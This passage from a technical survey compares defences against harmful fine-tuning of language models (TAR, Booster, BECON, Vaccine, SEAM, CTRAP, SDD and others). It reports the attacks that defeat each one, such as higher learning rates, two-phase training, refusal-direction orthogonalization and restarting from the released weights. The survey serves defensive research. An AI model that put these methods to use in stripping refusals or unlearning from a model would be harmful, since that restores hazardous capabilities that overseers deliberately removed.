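Tamirisa and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions that test expert knowledge related to weapons without directly asking for dangerous details. They ran 26 attacks on the biosecurity model and 24 on each of the others, most of them for 500 steps. The table gives accuracy on these questions, where guessing would again score 25%.

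| Restricted subject | Original model | TAR, before attack | TAR, after attack (average) | General knowledge, original | General knowledge, TAR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 28.1% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 28.4% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 23.6% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

Fine-tuning recovered little performance on average. In biosecurity, where the attacks worked best, the attacked model scored 10.2 points above chance, about a fifth of the original model's 45.5. The four other safeguards that Tamirisa and colleagues tested scored between 61% and 66% in that subject after the attacks.

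The averages probably make TAR look stronger than it would be against a competent attacker. The suite varied the optimizer, learning rate, batch size and training text, and included biology text that the defender had not used. But some of the attacks were unlikely to teach the model much. Of the 26 biosecurity attacks, two trained only on harmless text, two used a learning rate a tenth of the lower rate in the simulated attacks, and four used momentum or Adadelta at rates so low that they may hardly have changed the weights. Only two of the 26 used LoRA, and Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance to LoRA was uneven.

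TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score by an average of 10.6 percentage points. Reducing λ_TR from 4 to 1 limited the biosecurity model's drop, leaving its score at 62.5%, but raised its average accuracy on hazardous questions after attack from 35.2% to 39.9%.

Legitimate users could still fine-tune the protected models. Training on economics text raised the biosecurity model's score on economics questions from 59.7% to 64.7%, and its WMDP score by only two points. This test used a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶, well below the rates in the simulated attacks, so it doesn't show how the models would respond to more intensive fine-tuning.

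When TAR did withstand an attack, the attacked model also lost much of its general knowledge. Tamirisa and colleagues consider this acceptable because the loss falls on the attacker. But it could also affect a legitimate user whose training data happens to contain some restricted material. CTRAP, a later defence, is designed so that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's general abilities.

The results for refusals were much weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned for ten passes on 541 conversations in which an assistant complies with harmful instructions. They then measured how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) succeeded.

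| Model | Conversation score (out of 10) | Jailbreaks that succeed, before attack | After attack (average) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary refusal training | 8.1 | 14.7% | 72.5% |
| TAR | 6.3 | 31.4% | 63.9% |

TAR made the model more than twice as easy to jailbreak before any fine-tuning, and its advantage after fine-tuning was less than nine points. A user who never fine-tunes the model is therefore worse off with this version of TAR, which violates the stability condition for immunized models. Tamirisa and colleagues suggest combining TAR with a stronger initial safeguard.

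### Booster: one simulated step

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Booster*, reduced the simulation to a single step. They wanted to protect fine-tuning services, where customers upload data and the provider trains and hosts the model. A customer may mix harmful examples into otherwise ordinary data. The provider prepares the model in advance by minimizing

f(w) + λ × [h(w) − h(w − α × ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖)]

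where w is the model's weights, f is the loss on refusals and h is the loss on harmful answers. The bracket measures how much h would fall if an attacker took one step of length α. Unlike TAR, Booster penalizes the attacker's progress and not the level of the loss afterwards.

For a small step, the bracket is approximately α × ‖∇h(w)‖, so Booster roughly penalizes the size of the harmful gradient. This favors weights where the harmful loss is nearly flat, whether that loss is high or low. At the end of preparation, the harmful loss was 1.74 with Booster and 3.92 with ordinary refusal training. By that measure, the Booster model started closer to giving harmful answers, but it moved toward them more slowly.

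Huang and colleagues had tried a loss like MLAC's, which directly raises the harmful loss h after the simulated step. But h exploded, and the model answered every prompt by repeating one word. Penalizing progress avoids this because the model can't lower the bracketed term merely by raising h.

In the main experiments, they prepared Llama 2 7B with 5,000 refusals and 5,000 harmful answers. They then trained it with LoRA for 20 passes through a customer's dataset that was 10% harmful and 90% a simple task, classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They used a classifier to measure the share of the model's answers to harmful requests that were unsafe.

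| Customer's examples | Training steps | Unsafe answers, ordinary refusal training | Unsafe answers, Booster |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 500 | 1,000 | 13.6% | 3.8% |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 33.7% | 8.3% |
| 1,500 | 3,000 | 63.9% | 20.1% |
| 2,000 | 4,000 | 74.0% | 33.6% |
| 2,500 | 5,000 | 75.3% | 50.9% |

With 1,000 examples, Booster cut unsafe answers by about three quarters, with no loss of accuracy on the customer's task. But with 2,000 examples, its rate of unsafe answers was almost exactly the ordinary model's rate with 1,000, so doubling the number of examples was enough to offset Booster's protection. In an experiment with general instructions, where training made 100 passes over the customer's 700 examples (7,000 steps), Booster lowered the rate of unsafe answers only from 40.7% to 36.7%.

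Huang and colleagues also tested Booster on two newer models. In the standard attack with 1,000 examples, it reduced unsafe answers from 64.3% to 11.2% in Gemma 2 9B and from 25.5% to 1.6% in Qwen2 7B. However, its results depend heavily on its settings. In the Llama experiment, increasing α from 0.1 to 0.5 raised unsafe answers from 8.3% to 72.4%, more than double the rate with no defence.

These results are more informative about fine-tuning services than about open weights. A service provider controls the training procedure, which here used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, a fiftieth of the rate used to prepare the model. Someone who downloads the weights can raise the rate, train only on harmful examples and continue for as long as they like.

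### Simulation length, cost and range

The four main methods differ widely in what they simulate.

| Method | Steps per round | Simulated attacks | Restricted data available to the defender |
|---|---:|---|---|
| IMMA | 1, continuing from the previous round | One adaptation method at a time | 20 images in the relearning tests |
| PATRONUS | 20 | Two optimizers, four learning rates, seven batch sizes | About 50,000 images for the decoder |
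| TAR (biosecurity) | 64 | Three choices of text, two learning rates | About 62,000 passages |
| Booster | 1 | One step of fixed length | 5,000 answers |

IMMA simulates a longer attack than the steps in a single round, because its simulated attacker keeps its progress across 1,000 rounds. Booster restarts from the current model each time, so it never simulates more than one step of an attack.

IMMA takes six minutes and 15 gigabytes of memory on one processor. Booster needs three gradient calculations per update instead of the usual one, and it increased preparation time from 0.54 to 1.86 hours and peak memory from about 49 to 58 gigabytes. TAR ran on eight processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, even with the first-order approximation and part of the optimizer's data moved out of that memory. Models with a trillion weights would need far more, and Tamirisa and colleagues list the computation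 needed to scale up as a limitation.

A simulated attack may need little data. Huang and colleagues found that 50 harmful answers worked about as well for Booster as 5,000, with unsafe rates of 5.1% and 4.0%. With only 20, the defence failed and the unsafe rate was 54.0%. The test attack used harmful examples from the same collection as the defender's, so 50 might not be enough against a different kind of harmful data.

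The defender's harmless data also needs checking. The supposedly harmless instructions in TAR's first release contained a lot of restricted material, which left the model vulnerable to prompts. Tamirisa and colleagues fixed the problem by cleaning the data and retraining the models.

### What 64 steps can reveal about 1,000

If an attacker recovers the restricted ability during a short simulation, the defender learns before release that the block has failed. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because the simulation only tests weights that the attacker can reach in that many steps. At the same learning rate, 500 steps of Adam can move the weights about eight times as far as 64 steps.

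Protection can still last for many more steps than were simulated. In one 1,000-step attack on TAR's biosecurity model, the entropy stayed near its maximum for about 200 steps. The attacker's loss then levelled off and never fell below 7. The same attack undid LLMU, an unlearning method, in fewer than 20 steps. Tamirisa and colleagues also trained versions of TAR with 8, 16, 32 and 64 simulated steps and found that longer simulations kept the loss higher for longer, which suggests that a defender can increase protection by using more computation.

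But the ratio of protected steps to simulated steps varies. Against Adam, SOPHON's block lasted about 50 times as long as its simulation. PATRONUS's began to fail at about 25 times the simulated length, and TAR's was reliable for about eight times. These figures come from different models, datasets and definitions of failure, so a defender can't use them to predict how long a new block will last.

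The variety of simulated attacks can matter as much as their length. An early version of TAR simulated 64-step attacks but failed against attackers who trained in two phases, one on harmless text and the other on biology. These attacks raised accuracy on biosecurity questions to 58.7%. Tamirisa and colleagues then added a 64-step two-phase attack to the simulation. Afterward, two-phase attacks almost eight times as long (500 steps) reached only 29.7%, and the average over all 26 attacks fell from 44.9% to 35.2%. They could add the two-phase attack only because it had already been discovered.

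Even the order of the training examples affected TAR's resistance. A software library had ignored the random seeds that Tamirisa and colleagues set, so their original test attacks presented the data in orders that the simulated attackers had also used. After Qi and colleagues reported that resistance at 1,000 steps depended on the order, Tamirisa and colleagues fixed the error and repeated a 1,000-step attack with five different orders. The loss stayed high for the first 500 steps in all five runs, but the results varied after that.

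## Reshaping the loss so that harmful training is slow

Some researchers have tried to shape the loss on the restricted task so that gradient descent reduces it slowly, instead of simulating attacks. For simple models, an exact theory relates the shape of a loss to the speed of training.

### Curvature and the condition number

Take a loss with only two weights, x and y, shaped like a bowl with its lowest point at zero:

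L = ½ (a x² + b y²), with a larger than b

The gradient is (ax, by). Curvature is how fast the slope changes as a weight moves. Here it is a along x and b along y. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and for this bowl it has a and b on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The condition number κ is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, or a/b. A round bowl has κ = 1, and a long, narrow valley has a large κ.

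One step of gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηa and y by 1 − ηb. If η is above 2/a, x overshoots zero by more at each step and training diverges, so the steep direction limits the learning rate. At η = 1/a, x reaches zero in one step, but y is only multiplied by 1 − b/a, or 1 − 1/κ. In a narrow valley, where κ is large, any learning rate small enough to avoid divergence therefore makes slow progress in the gentle direction.

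A classical result extends this to any loss that curves upward by at least some fixed amount in every direction. With a suitable constant learning rate, the weights w_t after t steps satisfy

‖w_t − w\*‖² ≤ (1 − 1/κ)^t × ‖w₀ − w\*‖²

where w₀ is the starting point and w\* the optimum. With κ = 10, the factor after 100 steps is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003, so almost none of the squared distance can remain. With κ = 10,000, it is 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.99, so as much as 99% may remain.

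### Immunizing a linear model

Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, used this result to define an immunized model. Their model multiplies each input by a square matrix θ to produce features. The attacker keeps θ fixed and uses gradient descent to train a linear layer on top, with squared error as the loss. Apart from a constant, the Hessian of the attacker's loss is

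H = θᵀKθ, where K = XᵀX

and each row of X is one input. K records how much the inputs vary in each direction. The model is immunized if it meets three conditions:

- on the restricted task, κ is much larger with the model's features than with the raw inputs;
- on the original task, κ is no larger than with the raw inputs;
- the model still performs the original task about as well as before.

The raw inputs serve as the baseline here, much as a randomly initialized network does in Henderson and colleagues' measures.

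The labels do not appear in H, so the defender needs only restricted inputs but cannot block just one labelling of them. The same is true of SOPHON's uniform loss.

Whether a suitable θ exists depends on how the two datasets vary. Suppose the inputs have two features, and K has diagonal entries 4 and 1 for the original data and 1 and 4 for the restricted data. Both condition numbers are 4. If θ doubles the second feature, the entries become 4 and 4 for the original data and 1 and 16 for the restricted data, so κ falls to 1 on the original task and rises to 16 on the restricted one. If the two K matrices are proportional, κ is the same for both tasks for any θ, so immunization is impossible.

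Zheng and colleagues also consider it impossible to maximize one condition number and minimize the other if the datasets' main directions line up in the same order. This test is too strict, because immunization can work in some of the cases it rules out. For example, if the entries are 10,000 and 1 for the original data and 4 and 1 for the restricted data, shrinking the first feature to a hundredth of its size lowers κ from 10,000 to 1 on the original task and raises it from 4 to 2,500 on the restricted one.

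To find θ, they add two regularizers, or penalty terms, to the ordinary loss on the original task. Written in terms of the curvatures σ (the singular values of H), these are

R_well = ½ (σ_max² − mean of σ²), for the original task

R_ill = 2 / (mean of σ² − σ_min²), for the restricted task

R_well is zero when all the curvatures are equal, and R_ill shrinks as the smallest curvature falls further below the rest. A small enough step on R_well alone provably lowers κ if no other curvature ties with the largest. A small enough step on R_ill alone provably raises κ if no other curvature ties with the smallest. These guarantees do not cover training on both regularizers and the ordinary loss together, so the defender has to balance the terms by trial and error.

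Zheng and colleagues tested linear models on house prices, with 79 input features, and on 90 pairs of handwritten-digit tasks. For deep networks, they started from models trained on ImageNet and immunized only the last layers against recognizing either car models or the country where a photograph was taken. The table shows how many times larger κ became, compared with raw inputs for the linear models and with the same network before immunization for the deep networks.

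| Model and restricted task | κ on restricted task | κ on original task | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Linear, house prices | × 18.9 | × 0.05 | – |
| Linear, digits | × 6.3 | × 0.15 | – |
| ResNet-18, cars | × 2.4 | × 0.70 | 68.2% → 62.4% |
| ResNet-18, countries | × 3.3 | × 0.40 | 68.2% → 65.0% |
| Vision transformer, cars | × 7.9 | × 0.32 | 81.8% → 82.8% |
| Vision transformer, countries | × 20.9 | × 0.70 | 81.8% → 83.2% |

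In every row, the method raised the condition number κ for the harmful task and lowered it for the original task. IMMA, which Zheng and colleagues tested for comparison, raised κ on both tasks in the linear experiments. Their main score divides the first ratio by the second. It is 356 for house prices, but about half of that (on a logarithmic scale) comes from making the original task easier. Resistance depends only on the first ratio. If the number of steps grows in proportion to κ, an attack on the ResNet car model would take only 2.4 times as long.

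The definition also assumes that the attacker trains only a linear layer, by gradient descent, on fixed features. With squared error, an attacker can instead calculate the best linear layer from a formula, which takes a fraction of a second with 79 features. If θ is invertible, that layer fits the restricted data exactly as well as one trained on the raw inputs. An attacker with a deep network's weights can also retrain the feature extractor, and the condition number of the original H then no longer describes the optimization problem.

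### Why a slow bound does not prove slow training

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, object that a large κ does not guarantee slow training. The classical result limits how far the weights can be from the optimum, so it guarantees fast training when κ is small but very little when κ is large.

For example, suppose the bowl has a = 10,000 and b = 1, so κ = 10,000, and the attacker starts at x = 1, y = 1, where the loss is 5,000.5. After one step at the learning rate 1/a, x is zero, y is 0.9999 and the loss is about 0.5. The step removes 99.99% of the loss because almost all of it lay in the steep direction.

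Nguyen and colleagues therefore derive a lower bound on the attacker's remaining loss. Let gap_t be the difference between the loss after t steps and the lowest possible loss. For κ above 2 and most usable learning rates,

gap_{t+1} ≥ (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t+1)} × gap₀ − c × Σ_i (1 − 1/κ)^{3(t−i)} × ‖∇L(θ_i)‖²

where c is close to the learning rate when κ is large. The sum should run over every step from i = 0. The published version starts at i = 1, but the bowl example would then violate it. To guarantee slow training, the defender needs a large κ and also small gradients, and the gradients have to stay small all along the attacker's path. The proof assumes a bowl-like loss and plain gradient descent on the full dataset, so for a language model it is a guide to design and not a guarantee.

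### BECON's two additions to refusal training

Nguyen and colleagues' method, BECON, trains a model on refusals while minimizing

L_refusal + λ₁ × L_plateau + λ₂ × min_k ‖g_k‖² − λ₃ × max_k ‖g_k‖²

The plateau term reduces harmful gradients. Like Booster, BECON takes one step of fixed length ρ that lowers the harmful loss, and penalizes the improvement:

L_plateau = Σ w_i × [ℓ_i(θ) − ℓ_i(θ − ρ × ∇L_harm/‖∇L_harm‖)]

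Here ℓ_i is the loss on harmful example i. The weights w_i are larger for examples whose loss changes most, which is the main difference from Booster. A small gradient could also mean that the model has already learned to give harmful answers, but the refusal loss counteracts this. Before any attack, 0.67% of the BECON model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe, compared with 0.81% after ordinary refusal training.

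The last two terms are meant to raise κ. The Hessian of a model with billions of weights is too large to compute, so BECON uses the Gauss–Newton approximation, which estimates curvature from the gradients of individual examples. It splits each harmful batch into small groups and computes the average gradient g_k of each group. Up to a constant, the largest ‖g_k‖² is at most the largest curvature of the estimated matrix, and the smallest ‖g_k‖² is at least its smallest non-zero curvature. Raising the largest ‖g_k‖² and lowering the smallest therefore pushes these two curvatures apart. This adds only two gradient calculations to each update.

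The estimate is very coarse because, with a batch of 16 and groups of four, it uses only four gradients to estimate the curvature of the whole model. In theory, these gradients should be computed on answers sampled from the model, but the implementation uses the harmful answers in the dataset, though the two versions gave similar results. As a result, the last term enlarges one harmful gradient, while the plateau term is meant to shrink harmful gradients in general. Nguyen and colleagues checked the effect on κ in one added matrix of a small model, where the smallest curvature fell and the largest rose as intended.

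Their ablation suggests that both parts can help, but not always. On Llama 2 7B, when a customer's training data mixed maths problems with harmful examples, ordinary refusal training left 23.9% of answers unsafe. Adding only the curvature terms reduced this to 20.1%, adding only the plateau term to 10.4%, and adding both to 3.7%. With news articles instead of maths problems, the curvature terms alone did as well as the full method, at 13.6%. Zheng and colleagues' method, adapted to the same language model, gave no reduction.

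### BECON against services, open weights and relearning

In the fine-tuning service tests, a customer uploaded 1,000 examples, 20% of them harmful, and the provider trained on them with LoRA. BECON had the lowest rate of unsafe answers in eight of nine combinations of model and task. On Llama 2, its rates were 11.2% with film reviews, 13.6% with news and 3.7% with maths, compared with 14.3%, 15.9% and 9.1% for Booster. BECON also worked when the harmful examples came from a different collection. With film reviews and a 10% harmful share, 2.7% of its answers were unsafe, compared with 15.8% for ordinary refusal training.

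To test the open-weight setting, Nguyen and colleagues trained the protected Llama 2 models only on harmful examples, first for longer and then at higher learning rates. The table shows the share of unsafe answers.

| Passes through the data | Learning rate | TAR | Booster | BECON |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 10⁻⁵ | 42.6% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 50.6% | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 10⁻⁵ | 54.5% | 24.3% | 27.5% |
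| 50 | 10⁻⁵ | 55.1% | 48.8% | 50.2% |
| 100 | 10⁻⁵ | 54.9% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| 5 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 56.1% | 34.5% | 34.3% |
| 5 | 10⁻⁴ | 55.8% | 49.1% | 47.9% |

At the lowest learning rate shown, BECON's protection holds for five to ten passes, is clearly failing by 20 and has mostly gone by 50. Raising the learning rate is even easier for the attacker, because it requires no extra computation. At ten times the rate, five passes do nearly as much harm as 50 at the original rate. BECON is also hardly better than Booster in this setting, although it is based on a theory of curvature. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model, and each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

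The plateau term is one possible explanation. BECON tests for flatness at a distance of ρ = 0.1 from the current weights. With ten million trainable weights and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, one step of Adam covers a distance of about 0.03, so an attacker moving in a steady direction would cover 0.1 in about three steps. This comparison is rough because the defender and attacker train different added matrices. The flat region evidently extends well beyond 0.1, but BECON's training does not check how far.

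Nguyen and colleagues accept that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but does not prevent it. They cite Rosati and colleagues, who developed a curvature-based method called SpecDef and proved that defences acting on curvature alone face fundamental limits. An attack that updated all the weights left unsafe answers below 6%, but it used only 100 harmful examples and at most five passes, probably about 35 steps.

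BECON also made unlearning, the deliberate removal of a capability, harder to reverse in short attacks. Nguyen and colleagues removed biosecurity knowledge from the language model Zephyr 7B and then fine-tuned it on some of the removed text. After three passes, accuracy on hazardous questions rose from 26% to 51% with an ordinary unlearning method but stayed at 26% with BECON's terms added. With 60 examples of the removed text, accuracy was 63% with the ordinary method and 36% with BECON's terms.

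BECON preserves most of the model's usefulness to legitimate users. After harmless fine-tuning, the protected Llama 2 scored 93.5% on film reviews (93.9% without BECON), 88.5% on news (84.1% without) and 16.0% on maths problems (18.2% without). Before fine-tuning, BECON left general knowledge almost unchanged but lowered accuracy on a set of school science questions from 76.3% to 71.7%.

### Keeping refusals stable when the model changes

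The defender can also flatten the loss on refusals. The attacker may then move the weights some distance before the model stops refusing. Zloczower and colleagues describe several methods of this kind with one formula:

minimize over θ: max_{δ in Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λ × L_capability(θ)

L_align is low when the model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones well. The defender looks for the change δ, within a limited set Δ, that damages this behaviour most, and trains the model to behave well despite it. In practice, δ is usually a single step of length ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, so each update takes two gradient calculations. The methods differ mainly in what δ changes.

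*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) applies δ to the activations. Huang et al. observed that harmful fine-tuning shifts a model's activations even on requests it was trained to refuse, and that the shift grows with the share of harmful data. If fine-tuning adds a matrix U to a layer's weights, the layer's output on input x changes by Ux. The defender cannot know U in advance, but can simulate its effect by perturbing the layer's output during safety training. *Vaccine* needs only examples of refusals, not harmful answers.

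Vaccine's benefit was modest and shrank as the share of harmful examples grew. With 1,000 customer examples, 5% of them harmful, it reduced unsafe answers on Llama 2 from 52.6% to 42.8%. With 20% harmful, it reduced them only from 60.0% to 56.6%. A larger ρ lowered the rate of unsafe answers but made the model worse at the customer's task. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on Llama 2 with film reviews, Vaccine did worse than ordinary refusal training (44.2% unsafe against 36.3%). After 100 passes of harmful training, its rate reached 59.4%, the highest of any defence in that comparison.

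Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, apply δ to the weights and also take account of the fact that models forget some refusals sooner than others. Their method, VAA, first fine-tunes an ordinary safety-trained model on general instructions mixed with 10% harmful data. Any refusal that turns into a harmful answer during this trial goes into a vulnerable group, and the rest form a second group. VAA then trains on

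(1 − λ) × ℓ_i(θ) + λ × ℓ_i(θ + δ_i)

where ℓ_i is the loss on group i and δ_i is the most damaging change for that group. λ rises from 0 to 1 during training, so the model learns to refuse before it learns to refuse under disturbance. VAA draws more examples from whichever group currently has the higher loss.

Chen and colleagues tested VAA against fine-tuning of all the weights. After fine-tuning on film reviews mixed with 10% harmful data, 20.0% of answers were unsafe, compared with 32.9% after ordinary refusal training. Without the grouping, 26.4% were unsafe, so treating the vulnerable refusals separately provided about half of the benefit. Unlike Vaccine's advantage, VAA's did not shrink as the attack grew within the range tested. It was about 13 points after both one and five passes, and slightly larger with 20% harmful data than with 10%. But five passes came to only 625 steps, and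 they acknowledge that VAA does not fully prevent the loss of refusals.

Sharpness-aware unlearning uses the same formula to remove a capability. It replaces L_align with an unlearning loss, so the model should still lack the capability after any small change to its weights. LoX involves no further training. According to Zloczower and colleagues, it finds the main directions in which safety training moved the weights and pushes the weights further along them, which is supposed to put the model in a flatter region. An attacker who can download the model from before safety training could start from that instead.

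All four methods protect a limited region around the released weights, and an attacker can train until the weights leave it. In Zloczower and colleagues' longer attacks, Vaccine and sharpness-aware unlearning failed to stop such attacks on any of four models, while VAA kept one from becoming very harmful.

### Blocking the harmful gradient altogether

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, try to stop harmful examples from producing any gradient in most of the network. They insert a fixed gate after the last transformer layer. To build it, the defender runs harmful examples through the model, collects the hidden states h and finds the directions in which none of them has any component. The matrix W projects a hidden state onto those directions, so hW is zero for the collected examples. The gate then computes

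O(h) = (h W hᵀ) × h

which rescales h by a single number. Every term in this layer's gradient contains hW or its transpose, so the gradient vanishes for the collected examples. A second layer divides by the same number to restore h, and the model's answers stay almost exactly the same.

If hW is exactly zero, the first of the two layers outputs zero and the second cannot recover h. If hW is only close to zero, the two layers together return h unchanged, and by the chain rule the gradient also passes through unchanged. The working version therefore calculates ‖hW‖/‖h‖ and sets the gradient to zero if the ratio is at or below a threshold. An attacker whose training code leaves out this rule would get the ordinary gradient.

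Huang and colleagues exclude such an attacker by assuming that the provider has protected the gate, for example by encrypting it or merging it with neighbouring computations, so that nobody can easily remove, bypass or retrain it. This assumption is much stronger than those the other methods in this section require, and it does not hold for ordinary open weights, where users run the model with their own code.

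Under that assumption, the gate worked perfectly in the main test. Harmful fine-tuning on one collection of 100 examples raised the success rate of harmful requests from 1% to 74% on an unprotected Llama 3.1 8B, but left it at 1% on the protected model. This result was almost guaranteed, because the defender had set the threshold high enough to block every example in a reference set that included the attacker's training data. On the most varied of the three collections, the same strict threshold also stopped legitimate users from training on 31% of harmless examples for Llama and 21% for Qwen3 14B.

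The gate stays fixed, but the layers before it can still change. If some harmful examples outside the defender's set get past the threshold, they alter the hidden states the gate depends on. Huang and colleagues report that the gate usually still works after small updates of this kind but can fail after large enough ones. Collecting more harmful examples helps only up to a point, because with enough of them, their hidden states together use every direction.

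## Making harmful fine-tuning damage the model

The defences described so far mostly try to keep the loss on harmful data high while an attacker trains. Several newer ones let that loss fall, but arrange the weights so that the model's general ability falls as well. The attacker should end up with a model that no longer refuses harmful requests but can't answer them usefully. Zloczower and colleagues call this self-destruction. Henderson and colleagues used the term more broadly, for any task-blocked model.

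### SEAM: setting two gradients against each other

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, link harmful and ordinary training directly. In their method, SEAM, g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary instructions. SEAM minimizes the cosine similarity of the two:

L_sd = (g_a · g_b) / (‖g_a‖ × ‖g_b‖)

This is 1 when the gradients point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. A step of gradient descent on harmful data moves the weights by −η × g_a, where η is the learning rate. This changes the benign loss by about −η × (g_a · g_b), so the benign loss goes up if the dot product is negative.

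For example, a model with two weights might have g_a = (3, 4) and g_b = (−4, −2), whose cosine is about −0.89. With η = 0.01, the attacker moves the weights by (−0.03, −0.04). The harmful loss falls by about 3 × 0.03 + 4 × 0.04 = 0.25, and the benign loss rises by about 4 × 0.03 + 2 × 0.04 = 0.20. If g_b were (4, −3), at right angles to g_a, the benign loss would hardly change.

The cosine does not depend on the gradients' lengths, however. If g_b were a hundredth as long, L_sd would be the same, but the step would raise the benign loss by only 0.002. Both gradients also change as the weights change, and SEAM sets the angle between them only at the weights reached during training.

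The full loss has two more terms:

L = L_ul + α × L_up + β × L_sd

The unlearning term, L_ul, raises the harmful loss so that an attacker needs more steps and does more damage to the model along the way. Wang and colleagues apply a logarithm to this term to keep it from ruining the model. L_up, the loss on refusals of the same harmful prompts, is meant to preserve usefulness, although it includes no ordinary instructions. Without L_up, the model's general ability was close to chance. When they removed L_sd instead, attacks hardly affected general ability, so the opposed gradients seem to cause the damage.

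Minimizing L_sd requires the gradient of an expression that already contains gradients, and therefore products of the Hessian H with certain vectors v. SEAM estimates each product by moving the weights slightly and seeing how the ordinary gradient changes:

H v ≈ (g(θ + εv) − g(θ)) / ε

Two gradients for each loss are enough. A smaller ε reduces the theoretical error but increases rounding errors. Of the values tried, 0.001 worked well, while 10⁻⁶ and values of 0.01 or more did not. Including L_sd still roughly tripled the training time.

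### How SEAM held up

Wang and colleagues trained SEAM for 500 steps on 4,000 harmful examples and 4,000 ordinary instructions. They then fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 1,000 other harmful examples for 250 steps, repeating each attack 20 times. In the table, harmfulness is a classifier's average score for the model's answers, and ability is average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests, where guessing gives roughly 25%.

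| Attacker's learning rate | Harmfulness, undefended | Ability, undefended | Harmfulness, SEAM | Ability, SEAM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.3% | 51.7% | 2.6% | 47.9% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 77.5% | 50.6% | 3.1% | 42.7% |
| 8 × 10⁻⁵ | 80.4% | 49.7% | 5.5% | 39.3% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 78.8% | 49.8% | 0.2% | 25.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 79.5% | 50.2% | 0.0% | 26.6% |

The model trained with SEAM kept much of its ability and continued to refuse under the weaker attacks, but it collapsed under the two strongest. Sample answers from the collapsed model were strings of short words and punctuation.

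Wang and colleagues count a model as compromised if harmfulness exceeds 10% while ability exceeds 30%. None of their main attacks on Llama 2, some of which used 10,000 examples, compromised the model. But a few of their other results exceed both thresholds. Llama 3.1 8B reached 12.6% harmfulness with 35.5% ability at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and Llama 3.2 3B reached 17.5% with 40.4% at 10⁻⁴. When the defender trained on seven categories of harm and the attacker used the other seven, the weakest attack produced 11.7% harmfulness with 49.7% ability. SEAM still helped in all three cases, since harmfulness was far higher without it, but an attacker can evidently make the model harmful without destroying its ability.

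A collapsed model is hard to repair. Fifty passes over 10,000 examples raised its ability from 24.5% to at most 25.8%. But instead of repairing the collapsed model, the attacker can start again from the released file with gentler settings, and loses only the one failed run.

The trap did not stop orthogonalization, an attack that finds the direction in a model's internal features associated with refusing and removes it from the weights. The attack involves no gradient descent on harmful answers, so opposing gradients offer no protection, and it succeeded on 98% of harmful requests. Further training on more varied refusals cut its success rate to 36%.

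### CTRAP: collapsing after one simulated step

Yi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CTRAP*, specify what the damaged model should do. Like Booster, CTRAP simulates one harmful training step, but it then trains for collapse at the weights the step would reach:

minimize L_align(θ) + λ × L_collapse(θ − α × ∇L_harm(θ))

L_align is the usual loss on refusals and helpful answers. L_collapse is −log p("error") averaged over every position in a set of ordinary dialogues, so it is low when the model would output "error" whatever the context. The released weights should behave normally, but moving them in the harmful direction should bring the model closer to repeating "error".

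In the main test, Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B with LoRA for 20 passes over the data. When all 500 training examples were harmful, 11.3% of the CTRAP model's exchanges were harmful, compared with 65.5% for the model with ordinary safety training. One attacked model answered a question with "There are no" and then "error" over and over.

The evidence that collapse is responsible is weaker. The main results don't include a score for general ability after a harmful attack. Yi and colleagues plot the collapse loss and report that it rises as the trap activates, but by their own definition it should fall as "error" becomes more likely. The method is also sensitive to the length of the simulated step, α. In a small attack, 2.2% of exchanges were harmful at the default α of 0.1, compared with 8.4% at 0.05 and 10.8% at 0.5.

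### SDD: irrelevant answers to harmful prompts

*SDD* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) pairs about 8,000 harmful prompts with fluent answers to unrelated questions, such as a question about bullying with a biography of J.K. Rowling. It uses a text-similarity model to find answers that happen to be relevant and replaces them. The defender then fine-tunes on these pairs in the ordinary way, with no special loss.

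The argument is that training a model to give harmful answers makes its previous answers less likely. Since those were good answers, its general ability should suffer. This doesn't follow directly, because the probabilities depend on the prompt. A model can stop answering a question about weapons with a coffee recipe and still give the recipe to someone who asks about coffee. Chen and colleagues' theorem establishes only that ability can fall for some settings of a much simplified model. The last step of the published proof requires a sum of non-negative terms to be negative, though the theorem can hold without that step.

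After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, the original Llama 2 7B chat model gave answers with the highest harm rating to 80.0% of test prompts, while the SDD model gave no such answers. These figures exclude milder harmful answers. Harmful fine-tuning also reduced the SDD model's accuracy on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 47.0% to 29.3%. The comparison doesn't include an undefended model after the same fine-tuning, so it's unclear how much of the fall SDD caused.

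### Token Buncher: reinforcement learning as the attack

SEAM, CTRAP and SDD are designed to defend against an attacker who has harmful answers to train on. An attacker who uses reinforcement learning needs only the questions. The model writes several answers to each question, a separate reward model scores them for harmfulness, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

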